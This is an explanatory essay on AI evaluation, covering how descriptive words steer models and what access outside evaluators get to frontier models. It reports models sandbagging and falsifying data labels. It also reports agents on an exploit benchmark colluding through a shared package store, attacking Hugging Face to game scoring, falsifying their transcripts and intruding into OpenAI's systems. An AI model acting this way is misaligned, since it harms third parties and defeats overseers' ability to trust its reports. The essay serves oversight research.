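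A description can also steer a model without informing a human reader. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as "a digital shrug" and mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, which would lead people to expect broken text instead of false statements. For the word that meant single-sentence answers, it offered the synonym "lack", which few people would expect to shorten answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4.

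Training a new word requires access to the weights or the developer's help. Testing an ordinary word like "lack" requires only a prompt.

### When psychological terms help

People keep using words such as "smart" and "shy" partly because they help predict how others will behave. Zhou and colleagues borrow terms from psychology for the same reason. They keep "reasoning" and "comprehension", which seem meaningful for machines, and leave out "working memory" and "processing speed", which they consider uninformative about AI. Their forecasts on new tasks are good evidence that the terms they kept are useful, as long as each term is understood as the rubrics define it.

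The forecasts don't establish that each term names a separate ability. Six of the scales predict success nearly as well as the full set, and a few pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8. The label "mind modelling" can also suggest too much. Models that reason step by step scored higher on this scale, based on only about 300 questions, such as stories in which a character has a false belief. A higher score is a reason to expect more correct answers to similar questions, but it is weak evidence that the model understands other minds, which is a claim about how it reaches those answers.

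Numbers can make a broad term such as "reasoning" more useful. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Knowing only that the model can reason is not enough to predict these scores, but its level of ability and the demands of each test can together account for them.

Describing a model as having beliefs or intentions requires further evidence, such as the written reasoning that Cooney and colleagues required before counting a false reply as a lie. An investigator who suspects deception needs to settle whether the model is lying, but a developer who wants to reduce false statements may not.

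Calling a person sycophantic implies that several habits go together, so a user who sees a model praise bad poems may assume that it also gives up correct answers about physics under pressure. Evaluators can test this by measuring both habits in many models. If models that show more of one also show more of the other, a single word is a useful summary. If not, "praises poor work" and "gives up correct answers" will be better predictors, and neither description requires a theory of the model's character. The sycophancy vector that Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred from Llama to Qwen shows that one direction can produce similar behaviour in two models, but it doesn't show whether the two habits occur together without steering.

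## The access outside evaluators ask for and receive

Anyone can download an open model and try the methods described so far. Outsiders can study an unreleased model, or the inside of a closed one, only on terms that its developer accepts. Those terms have changed a great deal since 2023. Some evaluators now work in developers' offices and read internal records, but few published agreements mention activations or weights.

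### What researchers needed in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked how limited access was affecting research when GPT-4 was new. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having information such as the training data or architectural details. They counted how often published papers in different subfields had relied on each kind, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed.

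Research that evaluated models' abilities and safety mostly needed only sampling, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task. Interpretability research needed the most access, because it often involves reading and changing a model's internals. In several fields, researchers couldn't explain their results because they didn't know enough about the model's design or training. Some had dropped lines of work, including attempts to understand behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

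The count of papers understates the demand for deeper access because it leaves out these abandoned projects. A study that needed GPT-4's gradients, for example, could not have been done outside OpenAI, so it doesn't appear in the literature. The interviews partly correct for this. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that evaluation should move beyond testing behaviour, and agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for it. They disagreed about whether such methods were attainable, and the mixed results of later experiments have not settled the question.

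Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API", a programming interface for trusted researchers. Its core functions would be:

- information about a model's size, fine-tuning and training data
- the scores behind each token, and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- fine-tuning, with details of the procedure
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

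Developers could provide all of this without letting anyone read activations or weights. Bucknall and Trager expect access to internals to become more important if interpretability research produces reliable, standardised tests.

### Three access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need time. In a few days an evaluator can run existing tests, while several weeks allow them to design tests for the particular model, find the faults in those tests and run them again. Outside evaluators currently get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. More time can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can check surprising results before reporting them.

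Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels, and suggest when each might be suitable:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit | Corresponding term in the European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
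| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

The last column refers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025 for companies to sign. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", but doesn't specify what any of these involves.

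Charnock and colleagues are therefore interpreting the terms when they match them to the levels. On this reading, a company could meet the "best practice" standard by letting evaluators send prompts while telling them very little. The levels reflect what companies do now, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time. But if companies kept offering only black-box access, a standard based on common practice would give them no reason to offer more.

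Another standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on what is being evaluated, but someone still has to decide how much is sufficient.

### A few days before release

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo Research still found evidence that the version it tested sometimes deliberately underperformed and was strongly aware of being evaluated, according to *Scheming research*, its page listing evaluations.

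A good result from a short test is harder to interpret. In 2026 Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see its written reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

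Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. More days would have allowed more runs and more varied tests, but would not necessarily have shown how the model behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. Internal access would have helped with that question. Anthropic had tried to answer it for Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing features related to suspicious content, which requires the ability to change activations.

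Apollo tested a version of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at the end of development has a more basic limitation. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. An outsider could have the finished model's weights and learn nothing about these procedures. Apollo therefore concludes that evaluators should work inside the company, with the same access as employees.

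### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that were stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat, and about 700 agents eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

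METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes that count as proof of success, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

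Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, first to clear up how it had compiled the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts, for a total of six days. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

The main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Neither includes activations or weights. This text was enough to establish the order of events, how the agents divided up the work, and the reasons they wrote down for joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task.

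The text was also imperfect evidence. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications of this kind. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

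OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

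METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

An ordinary pre-release evaluation would probably not have predicted the attack. Apollo's 9 July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym runs, found no evidence that its risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of the comparison models. The agents had begun using the main message board the evening before. These findings are compatible because Apollo was comparing models in its own tests, while the behaviour at OpenAI arose when many agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could communicate.

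METR's report explains how the attack developed, but it doesn't establish which part of training made the agents willing to take part. METR says investigators need much more access to find that out. According to the news site The Decoder, they would have to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. It would also help to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. This would test whether the removed data caused the behaviour, but it requires at least partly retraining the model, which probably only the developer can do for a leading model.

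### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after details of the attack became public, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools.

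The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Weights alone would not answer that question, because it concerns how a company works as much as how a model behaves. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

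METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument has gaps, but they have to trust METR about the missing evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

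OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, signed on 16 November. OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for three of the organisations, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its own agreement.

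| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Replies from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
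| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, their full written reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four explicitly tasked with analysing model internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, but access to one can mean only permission to query it. In describing METR's access, OpenAI specifies sampling from the checkpoints.

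Checkpoints are useful even to someone who can only query them. If a model begins to deceive users halfway through training, an evaluator with several checkpoints can narrow down when this started and then look at what the model was learning at the time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in most detail. Transluce staff were due to start six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December. They can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and how any refusals affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also ask it to remove non-public information from the report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

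Apollo has a team of six and four months for the pilot, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

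These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

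More access to weights would not resolve this criticism. An evaluator who doesn't know that a test, log or incident exists can't ask for it, and an outsider would probably hear of it through employees' conversations. Mowshowitz also criticises the access, but he calls the four organisations credible partners and their investigations valuable. Transluce had barely begun its work by early December 2026 and Apollo's pilot will run into 2027, so neither has findings to judge yet.

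### Matching the access to the question

Many disputes about access concern whether a developer's claim is true, such as a claim that a model poses little risk. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on this subject. For a pilot review in 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents and interviews can reveal what the company left out of its report, but the evaluator still depends on the company to answer honestly.

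A reviewer can sometimes reject a published argument as too weak without running any new experiment. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR found problems with the sample size and with the wording and level of detail of the questions, which access to the weights would not have fixed.

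Different questions therefore need different kinds of access. The table combines these cases with the experiments on queries, internals and fine-tuning.

| Question | Most useful access | What would strengthen the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave on average? | Many queries to a fixed version, with known settings | Log-probabilities, which reduce the number of queries |
| Does it do something rare and harmful? | Records of real use, and log-probabilities | Activations and gradients, to estimate rates too low to sample |
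| Is it hiding a capability? | Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | A comparable honest model that has had the same training |
| What caused an incident? | The models involved, complete transcripts, staff, training data | Retraining without the suspected data |
| Is a developer's claim true? | The evidence behind it, and staff who can answer questions | Permission to repeat the developer's tests and publish the results |

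Only the questions about rare behaviour and hidden capability mainly require work on the model's internals or weights, and a developer could do that work on an evaluator's behalf. The last two questions depend heavily on what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, so someone who has an open model's weights but no records from its developer is poorly placed to answer them.

An evaluator may need several kinds of access at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on its own tests of companies' most capable internal models, with access to their full written reasoning, and on private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR needed the tests to learn what the models could do and the private information to learn what opportunities they had to do it. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public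 facts the public report could include.

Access alone doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. The inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic aren't fully repeatable, because outsiders would need the transcripts to repeat METR's analysis. By contrast, anyone with an open model's weights can rerun a published experiment on it.

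### Why developers refuse, and what they could offer instead

Developers most often withhold access to protect their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who learn how a company trains its models may later work with its competitors and unintentionally pass on what they know. Carlini and colleagues showed, through an attack, that even log-probabilities can expose facts about a model's architecture.

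Theft and misuse are related worries. A copy of the weights on an evaluator's computer gives attackers another target. Evaluators also sometimes work with versions that have no safeguards, and a dishonest evaluator could use one to help plan a cyberattack. Attackers have already targeted the evaluator METR, which disclosed two security incidents in 2026. They stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, but a similar theft would matter far more if the key gave access to an unreleased model.

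Access also takes employees' time. Staff have to set up accounts, explain unfamiliar systems, supervise visitors and check reports for confidential material, often just before a release. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions while OpenAI's own investigation was still going on.

Other industries deal with these problems routinely. Auditors sign confidentiality agreements, use accounts that expire, see only the files they need, and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Logs record which files they opened. Companies can save staff time by appointing one person to deal with the evaluator and adopting standard terms instead of negotiating each visit. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already invite outside evaluators when no law requires it. Those invitations show that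 companies find limited access worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence that deeper access, which companies have mostly refused, would be worthwhile too.

A controlled interface can provide the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights that someone could steal. The evaluator sends an instruction, such as "return the activations of layer 40 for these prompts" or "fine-tune on these examples and then run this test", and receives only the result. The developer can limit or log the requests. Bucknall and Trager's research API would be a more limited version of such an interface.

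With an interface of this kind, the developer can see the evaluator's questions and could train the next model to do well on them. The evaluator also has to trust that the answers came from the right model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement must protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, and considers using hardware and cryptography to do this.

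The hardware solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its data hidden even from the computer's operator. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and the enclave releases only the output that both have agreed on, such as a score. A single score reveals little about the weights or the questions, but the evaluator also learns little from it. Investigators who don't yet know what they are looking for need to read the model's replies and follow up on them, and each extra output can reveal more about the model.

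A cryptographic alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. The developer first publishes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights. After running the evaluator's test, the developer supplies a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced the answers. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. Such a proof would directly expose the fraud in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which a lender substitutes the answer for a different applicant. The evaluator would still need to know that the lender uses the fingerprinted model for its customers.

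Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time. The tools also protect only what passes through a computer. An evaluator could use them to probe activations without taking a copy of the model, but not to learn which incidents employees are discussing.

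Disputes over publication need a different solution, because by then the evaluator already has the information. OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable when the report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but that risk does less to justify removing evidence permanently. Transluce will give its complete report to a body with the authority to act on it, so someone other than the company's managers can check whether the evidence supports the public conclusions. In OpenAI's case that body is a committee of its own foundation's board, so outside readers still have to rely on the company's oversight of itself.
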